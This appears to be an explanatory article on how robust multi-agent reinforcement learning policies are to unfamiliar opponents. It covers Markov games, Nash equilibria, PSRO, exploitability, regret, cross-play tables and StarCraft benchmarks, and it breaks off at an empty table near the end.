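# Robustness of learned multi-agent policies to varied opponents, and how to test it

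## Policies, opponents and games

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents act in a shared world and at least one of them learns by trial and error. An agent is any decision-maker in that world, such as a poker program, a simulated robot or a car merging into traffic. Learning produces a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. A poker policy, for instance, takes the player's own cards and the bets so far and might return "fold with probability 0.3, call with probability 0.7".

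A policy's opponents are the other agents whose behaviour affects its score and whose goals at least partly conflict with its own. Developers train a policy against one set of opponents, but in use it may meet quite different ones. Robustness to opponents is, roughly, how little its score drops when that happens. Most of the evidence comes from games, because an experimenter can choose every opponent and measure scores exactly.

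### Markov games

The standard model of such a world is the Markov game, or stochastic game. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 by extending the Markov decision process, the usual model of a single agent in a changing environment, to several agents (Farina, *Markov (aka stochastic) games*). A Markov game consists of a set of agents, each with its own set of actions and reward function, a set of states, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the actions of all the agents.

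At each step, every agent observes the state and all agents choose their actions simultaneously. The transition function then determines the next state, and each agent receives its reward. This repeats until the game reaches a final state or a time limit. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and actions. Each agent aims to maximise its expected return, the sum of its rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. In the partially observed version of the model, each agent receives only its own observation, which may omit or blur much of the state, as in a card game with hidden hands.

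A chase game serves as the running example. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, released a family of small two-dimensional worlds. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, adapted one of them, in which two predators pursue two faster prey around two obstacles. The state consists of every agent's position and velocity. Each agent observes its own position and velocity exactly, but observes the rest mostly as signs that show whether another agent is to the left or right, and above or below. A predator's observation contains 22 numbers and a prey's contains 24. An episode lasts 25 steps, and the score is the number of collisions between predators and prey. *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a version with more animals, in which an agent can stand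 still or move in one of four directions. A collision in that version adds 10 points to the predators' score and subtracts 10 from the prey's, and a prey that leaves the field receives a small penalty.

### Zero-sum, cooperative and mixed games

Albrecht and colleagues sort games by how the agents' rewards are related. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, the rewards always add up to zero, so with two players one side's gain is the other's loss. In a common-reward game, which is fully cooperative, all agents receive the same reward. General-sum games put no restriction on the rewards and include mixed games, where the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

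The chase is mixed. The two predators work together, they oppose the prey, and the penalty for leaving the field costs the prey something without giving the predators anything, so the rewards do not cancel. (The collision count taken alone is strictly opposed: what is good for the predators is bad for the prey.)

In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent that earns the most reward for itself also does the most damage to the tested policy, but in a mixed game these can be two different opponents. A prey designed only to prevent the predators from colliding with it would run off the field and accept the penalty, while a prey that maximises its own reward might stay inside and risk a catch. Anyone who reports a result against "the strongest opponent" in a mixed game therefore has to specify which one they mean.

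### Best response and Nash equilibrium

Rock-paper-scissors is a Markov game with a single state and is small enough to work out by hand. The table gives the score of the player who chooses the row, and the other player gets the negative of that score.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) assembles 43 programs from old tournaments in which two programs play 1,000 throws against each other. One of the simplest plays rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%. Against it, rock earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points a throw on average, scissors earns 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, and paper earns 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. Always playing rock is therefore the best response,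 meaning the policy that scores highest against a particular fixed opponent, and it should win about 400 points over a full match. It would lose all 1,000 throws to a program that always plays paper.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so that no player gains by changing policy alone. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one: both players choose each option with probability one third. Every reply to the even mixture averages zero, including the cleverest. In two-player zero-sum games this holds quite generally. Each such game has a value, a score that the first player can guarantee by playing an equilibrium policy whatever the other side does, and for rock-paper-scissors the value is zero. (How much a best response gains against a policy, measured from a baseline such as this value, is the policy's exploitability.)

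But an even mixture also averages zero against the program that plays scissors too often, whereas rock would earn 0.4 points a throw. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, give this as the reason the repeated game is still an informative benchmark even though its equilibrium is well known.

An equilibrium policy guarantees much less outside two-player zero-sum games. Albrecht and colleagues describe a coordination game in which two agents each choose A or B, and each receives 10 points if their choices match and zero otherwise. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. If an agent from the first equilibrium is paired with an agent from the second, both score zero, even though each is playing an equilibrium policy.

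### Three ways to train a policy

The simplest method is to fix the opponents in advance. *Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this in a predator-prey task where the prey picks every move uniformly at random. Because the prey's policy is fixed, the predators don't have to adapt to a changing opponent. If only one agent is learning, the problem reduces to ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning, and when training goes well the result is close to a best response to the chosen opponents. However, training against a random prey does not reward predators for handling a prey that runs away.

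In self-play, a policy trains against current or past copies of itself, so no other opponents need to be supplied. In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe the plain version, which uses only the latest copy, as effective in transitive games, where A beating B and B beating C implies that A beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard counterexample. If the first policy always plays rock, the next learns paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each policy beats its predecessor on every throw, so a chart of wins against the previous version would show constant success even though the learner is repeating the same three strategies. A common remedy, fictitious self-play, draws the opponent at random from all past copies, and Zhang and colleagues credit it with producing more robust policies. However, all those copies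 come from the same learner, so they don't include any style of play it never discovered.

The third method trains against a growing population. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced it as policy-space response oracles (PSRO) in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. The loop begins with one or a few policies, often just random play. Simulated matches between the policies in the population fill a table of average scores. A solver treats that table as a small game in which each move is a choice of policy, and computes a mixture over the population, usually a Nash equilibrium. A learning algorithm (the "oracle") then trains a new policy as an approximate best response to opponents fixed at that mixture. The new policy joins the population and the loop repeats. As Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Policy Space Response Oracles*,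 it ends after a set number of rounds or when the estimated gain from a further best response falls below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues work through rock-paper-scissors. The population starts with rock, to which the best response is paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is paper alone, to which the best response is scissors. With all three present, the equilibrium is the even mixture, and no response gains anything. PSRO avoids the cycle that trapped plain self-play because the population keeps the old policies. In a large game, the learning algorithm finds only approximate best responses, so the end of the loop shows only that the search found no better policy with the computing it used.

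### The opponent as part of the environment

All three methods, in their different ways, choose the world in which the policy learns. To see why, write T(s′ | s, a, b) for the probability that state s leads to state s′ when the agent takes action a and its opponent takes action b. The agent has no control over b. If the opponent acts on the current state according to a policy π′, then what the agent experiences is an average over the opponent's choices:

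P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π′(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

The sum includes the opponent's policy, so a new π′ will in general produce a new P even if the rules of the game, T, stay exactly the same. Lowe and colleagues use this point to explain why learning is unstable while the other agents are learning too. Each agent's environment keeps changing for reasons that its own behaviour does not account for. The formula also applies after training, when a finished policy faces a new opponent.

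Changing the opponent can change the result of an action, even when the agent's observation and action stay the same. Suppose a predator chases a prey on a grid and catches it by ending a step in the same cell. The predator stands beside the prey and steps onto the prey's cell. This always works against a prey that never moves. Against a prey that chooses randomly among five equally likely actions, it works one time in five, when the prey stays put. It never works against a prey that always steps away.

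Changing the prey's behaviour also changes which situations come up. A prey that moves at random stays near its starting point, while one that flees spends its time far from the predators, against the edges of the field or behind an obstacle. A predator trained on random prey has little or no experience of those positions, so its behaviour there depends on how the learning algorithm happened to extrapolate. The two effects also compound, because a failed catch leads to positions that would not have arisen after a successful one. Lowe and colleagues warn that in competitive settings an agent can learn a strong policy by overfitting to its competitors' behaviour, and that such a policy is brittle and may fail when they change their strategies.

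Memory can help a policy adapt to its opponent. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, a program that counts the opponent's past throws can detect a bias towards scissors within a few dozen rounds and switch to rock. A policy that reads only the current positions has much less information about its opponent. This limitation is particularly relevant to small, readable policies, many of which have no memory.

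### Policies a person can read

Neural networks, the usual form for a learned policy, have thousands to millions of parameters, and nobody can follow a decision through them by eye. An interpretable policy takes a form that a person can read and follow. The most common such form is the decision tree, in which, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts it, each internal node is a condition on a feature of the agent's state and each leaf corresponds to an action. To choose an action, one starts at the top, checks the condition, takes the matching branch and continues until a leaf. The depth is the number of conditions on the longest path, so a tree of depth two checks at most two conditions and has at most four leaves. An invented example for one of the predators:

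```
Is prey 1 to the right?
├─ yes: is prey 1 above?
│       ├─ yes: move up
│       └─ no:  move right
└─ no:  is prey 1 above?
        ├─ yes: move left
        └─ no:  move down
```

A reader can trace all four cases in a minute and find faults without running an episode. No branch of the tree depends on prey 2, the other predator, the obstacles or any agent's velocity, so if both predators used it, they would chase the same prey. The tree doesn't include the prey's policy, however. It shows that the predator will move up when prey 1 is above and to the right, but whether the predator catches the prey depends on what the prey does next, just as it would if the predator used a neural network.

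Small trees produced by real training look much like this one. Milani and colleagues print a tree of depth two from a related task, in which three agents must spread out over three targets, and the tree sends its agent to one of them. Elsewhere they allow depths of up to six, or at most 64 leaves. Their trees make the decisions themselves, unlike what *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* calls surrogate models, which are readable stand-ins that help people understand an opaque policy while that policy still chooses the actions. Test scores for the opaque policy would be evidence about that policy only, not about its surrogate.

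Short programs are the other readable form of policy. One rock-paper-scissors tournament entry just plays whatever beats the opponent's last throw. Hennes and colleagues generate much longer programs by replacing the learning algorithm in the PSRO loop with a large language model. Each new member of the population is then source code, with comments if the prompt asks for them.

Decision trees for multi-agent tasks often come from distillation, which trains a simpler policy to imitate a stronger one, called the expert. The expert, typically a neural network, supplies the action it would take in each of many situations, and a tree-learning algorithm fits a small tree to those examples.

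## What it means to be robust to opponents

A developer who calls a policy robust to opponents may mean that it scores well on average, that no opponent in the test suite beats it badly, that no opponent of any kind could beat it badly, or that it never falls far short of the best score available. Each meaning has its own formula, and policies can rank differently under each.

### Four criteria

Let U(π, σ) be the expected score of policy π against opponent σ, and let the suite be the fixed set of test opponents. The average weights each opponent by p(σ), its share of the matches:

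U_avg(π) = Σ_σ p(σ) · U(π, σ)

With equal weights, this is the suite average. The suite worst case is the lowest score against any opponent in the suite:

U_min(π) = min over σ in the suite of U(π, σ)

Exploitability looks for the lowest score against every possible opponent, inside the suite or not, and measures how far it falls below v, the value of the game:

E(π) = v − min over all σ of U(π, σ)

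Regret against one opponent is the gap between U*(σ), the best score any policy could get against it, and the score the tested policy does get. Maximum regret is the largest such gap in the suite:

R_max(π) = max over σ in the suite of [U*(σ) − U(π, σ)]

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) reports the equally weighted average, the worst case and the maximum regret for policies that face unfamiliar co-players. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives the traditional formula for exploitability in two-player zero-sum games.

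An invented example shows how much results can differ between criteria. A developer has tested policies X, Y and Z against opponents A, B and C in a two-player zero-sum game with value 0.

| | A | B | C | Suite average | Suite worst case | Worst score against any opponent | Exploitability | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | +8 | +6 | −4 | 3.3 | −4 | −20 | 20 | 7 |
| **Y** | +2 | +2 | +1 | 1.7 | +1 | −9 | 9 | 8 |
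| **Z** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Best possible | 10 | 6 | 3 | | | | | |

X has the highest average score, Y has the best worst-case score in the suite, and Z has the lowest exploitability. X also has the lowest maximum regret, at 7 points. It falls 2 points short of the best possible score against A, 0 against B and 7 against C. Against A, where the best possible score is 10, Y scores 2 and Z scores 0, so their regrets are 8 and 10.

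These rankings depend on assumptions the developer had to make. The average of 3.3 treats the three opponents as equally common. If C accounts for more than half of all matches, and A and B share the rest equally, Y has a higher average than X. Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible score against each opponent, which is rarely known for certain. If someone found a policy that scores 5 against C instead of 3, X's maximum regret would rise to 9 and Y's would be the lowest.

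Adding opponents to the suite can lower a policy's worst-case score but never raise it, so the suite can reveal a weakness but can't rule one out. In this example, Y's worst-case score of +1 proves that the suite lacks Y's most damaging opponent, because no policy can guarantee more than 0 in a game of value 0.

### The case for each criterion

The average suits opponents whose behaviour doesn't depend on the tested policy, such as strangers on a gaming site who play one match and leave. Over many such matches the total matters, and large wins against A and B make up for an occasional loss to a player like C. But the weights are hard to choose. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, a 2012 paper, covers the case where a player has no probabilities for what kind of players the others are, and proposes minimising maximum regret instead.

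The worst-case score is a suitable measure when opponents search for weaknesses. An opponent who learns how to hold X to −20 can do so in every later match, which makes X's average against A, B and C irrelevant. Villin and colleagues also recommend the worst case when any score below some threshold is unacceptable, and give surgery as an example.

A single opponent can make the worst-case score useless for comparing policies. Outside two-player zero-sum games, a suite may include an opponent that holds every policy to the lowest score the game allows, say −30. Every policy then has a worst case of −30, whatever it scores against the rest of the suite. Maximum regret avoids this problem because the best possible score against that opponent is also −30, so every policy's regret against it is zero. As Villin and colleagues note, however, maximum regret requires computing a best response to every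 opponent in the suite, which becomes computationally demanding as the suite or the game grows.

Exploitability is the only one of the four that does not depend on the choice of test opponents. In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy with zero exploitability is an equilibrium policy, so it is safe even against an opponent that knows it in full, but it may not win much. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Equal Share*, point out that equilibrium policies need not exploit an opponent's mistakes, although they often beat humans because humans stray so far from equilibrium in complex games. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, uniformly random play averages 0 against the tournament programs, while the best of them averages 288 points a match. Lanctot and colleagues argue that a good agent needs both a high average and low exploitability.

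Exploitability also can't distinguish one equilibrium policy from another. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) demonstrates this in Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker with many equilibria. Training steered towards different equilibria produced policies whose worst-case scores were all about −1/18, the value of the game for the tested side, and differed by less than 0.0002. But against a fixed opponent that folded too often, the score changed steadily with the choice of equilibrium. A developer who expects weak opponents therefore has a reason to prefer one equilibrium over another.

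Villin and colleagues tested the effect of training for each criterion in a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators get 4 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The players' interests partly conflict, so the co-player counts as an opponent. The training set contained nine simple policies, such as always defecting or cooperating until the other player defects. The test set contained 512 small random variations of those nine. Each cell below gives the training result followed by the test result.

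| Training aimed at | Average | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average | 8.54 → 8.07 | 2.00 → 2.48 | 4.97 → 5.63 |
| Best worst case | 7.69 → 8.34 | 3.00 → 3.00 | 9.00 → 9.00 |
| Lowest maximum regret | 8.23 → 7.96 | 2.26 → 2.78 | 3.79 → 4.35 |

On the training set, each policy scored best on the criterion it was trained for. On the test set, the policy trained for the worst case also had the best average, ahead of the one trained for the average. This result is encouraging for worst-case training, but the test opponents were similar to the training opponents, and the policy had an obvious flaw. It never learned how to play with a co-player that would cooperate, because training concentrated so heavily on its most damaging opponent. That opponent always defects, which limits any policy to 1 point a round, or 3 in total. If two copies of the policy always defect, they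 earn 3 points each, while two cooperators would earn 12 each. That difference would account for the regret of 9.

The training goal matched the result less closely in a cooking game where two players cooperate to deliver soup. Even with the training partners, the policy trained for the worst case had a higher average score than the policy trained for the average, 266.9 against 209.7. With neural networks and limited training, the training goal doesn't reliably determine which criterion the finished policy does best on, so a developer has to measure the criterion that matters.

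*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) compares training goals in a more hostile setting, a two-team game with hidden information where the developer is unsure how likely each hidden type is. Policies trained to limit regret had lower worst-case regret than policies trained for an ordinary equilibrium, against all three opposing teams. The comparison with policies trained for the worst-case payoff was inconclusive, and the experiment covered a single map.

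### Exploitability beyond two-player zero-sum games

Published exploitability figures are not always directly comparable, even in two-player zero-sum games. Many papers give one number for a pair of policies, one on each side, but they combine the two exploitabilities differently. Suppose X and Y face each other in a symmetric game, and one has an exploitability of 20 and the other 9. Ganzfried's convention takes the larger value, 20. Adding the two gives 29. *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization* (2026) averages them, which gives 14.5. Some work on video games instead reports the success rate of a trained exploiter.

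The formula E(π) subtracts a worst-case score from the value of the game, but games with more than two players, or with interests that are not strictly opposed, generally have no single value. They can have several equilibria that give a player different scores. Ganzfried therefore extends exploitability to a whole set of policies, one per player, as the most that any one player could gain by changing policy while the others keep theirs. An exploitability of zero still means that the policies form a Nash equilibrium, but this guarantees only that no player gains by deviating alone. A player's score can still fall sharply when the others deviate.

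Ge and colleagues illustrate this with a three-player vote. Each player picks 0 or 1. If all three agree, everyone scores 0. Otherwise the two players in the majority get ½ each and the odd one out gets −1. "Everyone picks 0" is an equilibrium, and so is "everyone picks 1". As in the coordination game, an equilibrium policy fails when the others follow a different equilibrium. A player who picks 0 while the other two pick 1 scores −1. No policy can guarantee against losing. A player who picks 0 and 1 with equal probability still averages −½ against two opponents who always pick 1, and any other mixture does worse against two opponents who always pick its less likely option. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium policy also has the best guarantee, but *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that this no longer holds in general with more than two players.

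The vote is a zero-sum game, so being zero-sum does not help by itself. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) explains why by adding a third player to an arbitrary two-player game. The third player makes no decisions and receives minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. The payoffs now add up to zero, but the first two players face the same problem as before.

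The best response may also differ from the most harmful opponent, as it can in the chase game. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studies groups of agents that try to stop a free-rider from taking more than its share. On a scale where 1 is a fair outcome and 6 is what a free-rider gets from an unprotected group, trained free-riders got only 1.20 to 1.51 against the best-defended policy. But these free-riders were trained to maximise their own reward, so they backed off when the group's resistance made claiming less rewarding. Where contests wasted the most, a free-rider that claimed every time took more than the trained ones did, so the results from trained free-riders made the policy look safer than it was.

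Low exploitability can coexist with weak play. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, trained agents for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which players compete for territory but need each other's support to advance. They estimated exploitability by playing one exploiter against six copies of the tested policy. An exploiter no better than the copies would win about one game in seven.

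They warn that an agent need not be strong at the game to do well on a version of this test in which the exploiter sees only a few samples of the agent's behaviour. For example, all the copies could play moves fixed in advance and unite against anyone who plays differently. The exploiter would face six allied copies and lose. A single copy seated among six strangers would have no allies, and its fixed moves might be terrible. The test measures how well a group of copies resists one outsider, but a developer usually wants to know how one copy fares among outsiders.

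### Strength, adaptation and other disturbances

A policy can be strong, meaning that it wins against good opponents, and still be easy to exploit. One copy of the best of the new Diplomacy agents scored 19.4% against six copies of DipNet, the previous leading program, where an even share is 14.3%. A lone DipNet agent scored only 0.8% against six copies of the new agent. Yet exploiters built against the new agents reached a win rate of 48%. The training method can matter as much as strength. In a fighting game, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a policy trained in single-player mode was easier to exploit than almost all of those trained in two-player mode.

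Which methods can make a policy hard to exploit also depends on the kind of game. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, note that the search methods behind the strongest board-game programs cannot minimise exploitability in poker, where players hide their cards. By contrast, nobody can exploit Policy Z, but it wins nothing from anyone in the suite.

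Adapting during play can make a policy robust, but it isn't always necessary. The even mixture in rock-paper-scissors ignores its opponent and has zero exploitability. A program that always plays whatever beats the opponent's last throw adapts on every turn, but an opponent who knows the rule beats it on every throw after the first. The three-player vote does require adaptation. No policy that ignores the others can avoid losing to two opponents who always agree, but a player who watches one round and then votes with them loses nothing afterwards. Ge and colleagues prove that a learner can approximately secure an equal share in symmetric games of this kind if all its opponents use the same strategy and change it slowly enough for the learner to track. If either condition fails, no learner can secure an equal share in the worst case.

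All four formulas apply unchanged to adaptive policies, provided that U(π, σ) covers the whole match, including the rounds spent learning about the opponent.

Robustness to opponents is different from robustness to noisy observations or a changed environment. In the chase game, a prey that starts fleeing instead of moving at random is a new opponent. Blurred position readings change what the predator observes, and slippery ground changes what its moves do. For the predator, slippery ground can resemble a new opponent, since in both cases a familiar action produces an unfamiliar result, but each of these three changes needs its own test. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026) tests changed rules, with 30 strategies under 20 rule changes in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and 10 strategies under 5 rule changes in poker. Good performance in that test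 shows that a strategy tolerates new rules, but it is little evidence that the strategy tolerates new opponents.

### Whether one kind of robustness carries over to another

Testing a policy for one kind of robustness does not reliably show whether it has the others. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) provide the largest body of evidence for this in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They ran 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks involving robot hands, quadrotor swarms, traffic signals and voltage control in power grids. All the agents in a task shared one reward, so there were no opponents in the usual sense.

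The team trained policies without disturbances and then tested them under 13 kinds. Six affected observations through random noise, a step-by-step attack or a learned attack, each applied either mildly to all agents or more strongly to one. Another six affected actions, again across all agents or one, by mixing the agent's own policy with a random, greedy or learned hostile one. The last changed physical properties of the environment, such as mass. The team defined robustness as the expected return over a distribution of disturbances, which is closer to an average-case measure than a worst-case one, although for changed environments they reported the worst of 50 sampled runs. They measured resilience separately by starting an episode from the state a disturbance had produced and running it without further disturbance.

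Robustness to one type of disturbance did not reliably carry over to other types. Scores under two kinds of observation disturbance tended to rise and fall together, as did scores under two kinds of action disturbance, but the correlations between observation, action and environment disturbances were significantly lower. Correlations were also significantly lower between disturbances to one agent and disturbances to all of them. Li, Mao and colleagues call these types "uncorrelated", but their test shows only that the correlations differ, not that any of them is zero. Even so, a weak correlation makes one test a poor substitute for another.

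The study's closest equivalent to an opponent was a learned hostile policy that had a 20% influence on one teammate's actions. The study did not vary the opponent, so it does not directly estimate how well robustness to noise predicts robustness to opponents. However, it gives a reason to expect little transfer, because robustness to one disturbance poorly predicted robustness to another even within a single cooperative task.

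A high score without disturbances also did not reliably predict robustness. Under mild disturbances, the policies that cooperated best were usually the most robust, but this relationship weakened as disturbances became more severe. Policies trained with MADDPG, which keeps adding random noise to actions throughout training, were more robust to disturbed actions, while those trained with MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to disturbed observations.

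Robustness also kept changing during training after the ordinary score had levelled off, so two saved versions of a policy with the same score could differ in robustness. The team recommends keeping the version with the best combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience. Choosing each task's training settings in a similar way raised robustness by about 35% on average. That figure is probably optimistic, because the team used the same measures to select the settings and to evaluate them.

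## Why performance falls against new opponents, and how to measure the fall

### Two causes

As the chase game showed, a new opponent can lead a policy into situations that never came up in training, or make a familiar action fail in a familiar situation. Training from a wider range of positions may fix the first problem, but it does little for the second, which calls for training against other opponents.

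Suppose a predator trains on prey that stand still somewhere in the left half of the field, then meets a prey that stands still in the right half. The correct move is still to step towards the prey, and each step has the same effect as before. If the predator fails, it is because it never had to approach prey in the right half during training.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the second cause on its own. The game has only one situation, so when a policy that always plays rock loses to paper, its response must be the cause.

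The second cause also occurs in much richer games. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a widely used set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II, in which a separate learned policy controls each unit on one side and a script controls the other. In *SMAC-Hard*, Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained ten marines to fight eleven under two slightly different enemy scripts. A badly wounded marine should step back if the enemy fires at the nearest unit, but should step forward and draw fire while the others shoot if the enemy fires at the weakest. If the marine's observation is the same in both cases, no single action is right for both.

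Two standard learning algorithms, QMIX and MAPPO, won all or nearly all their battles after two million training steps against either script alone. When the enemy picked one of the two scripts at random, their win rates reached only 36.9% and 39.4%. (These figures show how hard it is to learn both responses at once. They don't measure a fall against an unseen opponent, because both scripts were present in training.)

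*Learning to play against any mixture of opponents* (2023) describes how the first cause can affect even a learner that estimates action values separately for each possible opponent. If an observation occurs only against opponent B, the learner's estimates for opponent A at that observation have received hardly any training.

### A test that separates them

The two causes usually occur together, but a developer can separate them by restarting matches from recorded positions. The developer saves positions from matches against the old opponent and from matches against the new one, then restarts play from each set with each opponent in control, and scores only the next few steps. An invented result for a predator, as the percentage of restarts that end in a catch within five steps:

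| Positions recorded against | Old prey takes over | New prey takes over |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prey** | 80 | 76 |
| **New prey** | 40 | 37 |

Changing the prey lowers performance by 3 or 4 points, while changing the positions lowers it by about 40, so this predator's main problem is with the positions. If the 76 and the 40 were swapped, its main problem would be how it responds to the new prey.

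The new positions may be harder for any predator, so the developer should also train a second predator from those positions. If it too catches the old prey only 40% of the time, the low catch rate is due to the positions and not to a fault in the tested policy. The scoring window has to be short, because a new opponent soon produces new positions of its own. If the policy has memory, the restart must also restore the observations that led up to the recorded position.

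Another approach is to change the training and see whether the failure goes away. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) did this in *OvercookedV2* for a cooking game in which an agent has to cooperate with a partner it has never met. They added states that might come up with unknown partners to the training data, and concluded from the results that poor coverage of states explained most of the failures in the original game. They then built a version with random events and information that only one player has. In that version, even exhaustive coverage was not enough for good coordination.

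Their study concerns partners, and the balance between the two causes may differ for opponents. Unlike a partner, an opponent that finds positions the policy handles badly has a reason to steer the game into them.

### The cross-play table and the seen–unseen gap

Detecting that a policy performs worse against new opponents requires neither test. The usual tool is a cross-play table, which has one row per policy and one column per opponent. Each row shows how one policy's score changes from opponent to opponent, and each column shows how different policies score against the same opponent.

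The most common summary of a row is the gap between seen and unseen opponents:

gap(π) = (mean score against seen opponents) − (mean score against unseen opponents)

Seen opponents took part in training, and unseen opponents were held out. A policy that performs much worse against unseen opponents has not necessarily overfitted to the seen ones, because the unseen ones may be stronger. A chess player who beats everyone at the local club can lose to a grandmaster without having overfitted to the club's players.

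One policy's row of scores can't settle which explanation is right, however much data it contains, but comparing scores within each column can, because there different policies face the same opponent. The invented example below gives win rates in per cent. Policy P trained against only A and B, while reference policy R trained against all four opponents with the same algorithm and the same amount of computing.

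| | A (seen by P) | B (seen by P) | C (unseen by P) | D (unseen by P) | Mean, A and B | Mean, C and D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 80 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 75 | 45 | 30 |
| **R** | 78 | 70 | 54 | 58 | 74 | 56 | 18 |
| **Best possible** | 90 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 85 | 65 | 20 |

P falls by 30 points. But R also falls by 18, although C and D are not new to it, so those 18 points probably reflect how strong C and D are. The remaining 12 are the estimated cost of novelty:

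corrected gap = gap(P) − gap(R) = 30 − 18 = 12

The columns also show that P falls short of R mainly against D, where it scores 18 points less. Against C, it scores only 4 points less, so most of its apparent weakness there is due to C's strength.

Regret makes the same correction but uses the best possible score instead of R's. P's regret averages 10 points against A and B and 20 against C and D. This rise of 10 must equal P's 30-point fall in score minus the 20-point fall in the best possible score. The two corrections differ slightly because R is not the best possible policy. Where the best possible score is unknown, evaluators have to use a trained reference policy instead. No reference can beat the best possible score, so the number of points by which P trails the reference against any one opponent is a lower bound on P's regret against that opponent.

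A small gap is not an achievement in itself, either. A policy that loses every match has a gap of zero.

### Joint policy correlation

An early measurement got around the problem of unequal opponents by drawing the familiar and the unfamiliar ones from the same pool. In their 2017 paper, Lanctot and colleagues ran the same two-player training experiment several times, changing only the seed of the random number generator. Each run produced a pair of policies that had learned together. The team then let the first player from every run play the second player from every run, for 100 episodes per pairing, and entered the results in a square table. The diagonal holds the pairs that trained together, and all other cells hold pairs that had never met. If D is the average on the diagonal and O the average off it, the proportional loss is

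R₋ = (D − O) / D

They called the effect joint policy correlation. Every policy contributes to both averages, so a difference between D and O can't come from one group of opponents being stronger than the other.

The clearest losses were in laser tag, a grid game in which a player scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. On the smallest map, D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On the largest map, where players see a smaller share of it, D was 20.15 and O was 5.71, a loss of 71.7%. The loss was only 0.3% in a game where players collected apples and could not tag each other, and 2.2% in one where they only had to reach their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues attribute the difference to how little coordination those two games need.

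They then trained policies with a parallel version of PSRO, the method that trains against a growing population. The loss shrank to 5.5% on the smallest map and 15.0% on the largest. The new policies did not score higher with their own training partners (28.20 on the smallest map and 18.72 on the largest), so the improvement came from pairings with policies they had not trained with.

Each cell adds up both players' rewards, so these percentages show that strangers tagged each other less in total. They don't show whether a particular player did worse against a new opponent, though they are often read that way. In a zero-sum game the sum would always be zero, so the measure would be useless. The paper's appendix gives a general form that computes a separate loss for each player, which is better where interests conflict. Dividing by D also assumes that rewards can't be negative. Since all the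 strangers came from the same training recipe, the percentages don't show how players would do against opponents built in some other way.

### Replacing the scripted StarCraft opponent

SMAC is an example of a whole field training and testing against one opponent. Its designers described that opponent as StarCraft II's built-in AI at the "very difficult" level. *SMAClite* (2023) tested this description on three of the battles by varying the difficulty level while keeping the random seed fixed and letting the learners' side act at random. The rewards matched to at least ten decimal places across all levels. The enemy units apparently follow a single order, written into each map file, to advance on a fixed point and attack whatever they meet.

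Deng and colleagues found that learned policies exploited the enemy's order to march to the learners' starting point. The learners can hide first, wait for some of the enemy units to get stuck there, and then kill them one at a time. To replace the order, the team had large language models write new scripts in the form of decision trees. In the resulting benchmark, SMAC-HARD, the enemy chooses among several scripts at random.

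Deng and colleagues trained four algorithms on the original battles for 10 million steps, then tested the saved policies against the new scripts. They call this a black-box test. In 12 of the 23 battles, none of the four algorithms ever won. The team concludes that the policies had overfitted to the default enemy.

The paper also reports results for the same algorithms trained against the new scripts, and the resulting policies can serve as references. The table gives QMIX's win rates in per cent for five battles. The policies in the first column trained for 2 million steps, and those in the other two columns trained for 10 million.

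| Battle | Default enemy, trained on it | New scripts, trained on default enemy | New scripts, trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|
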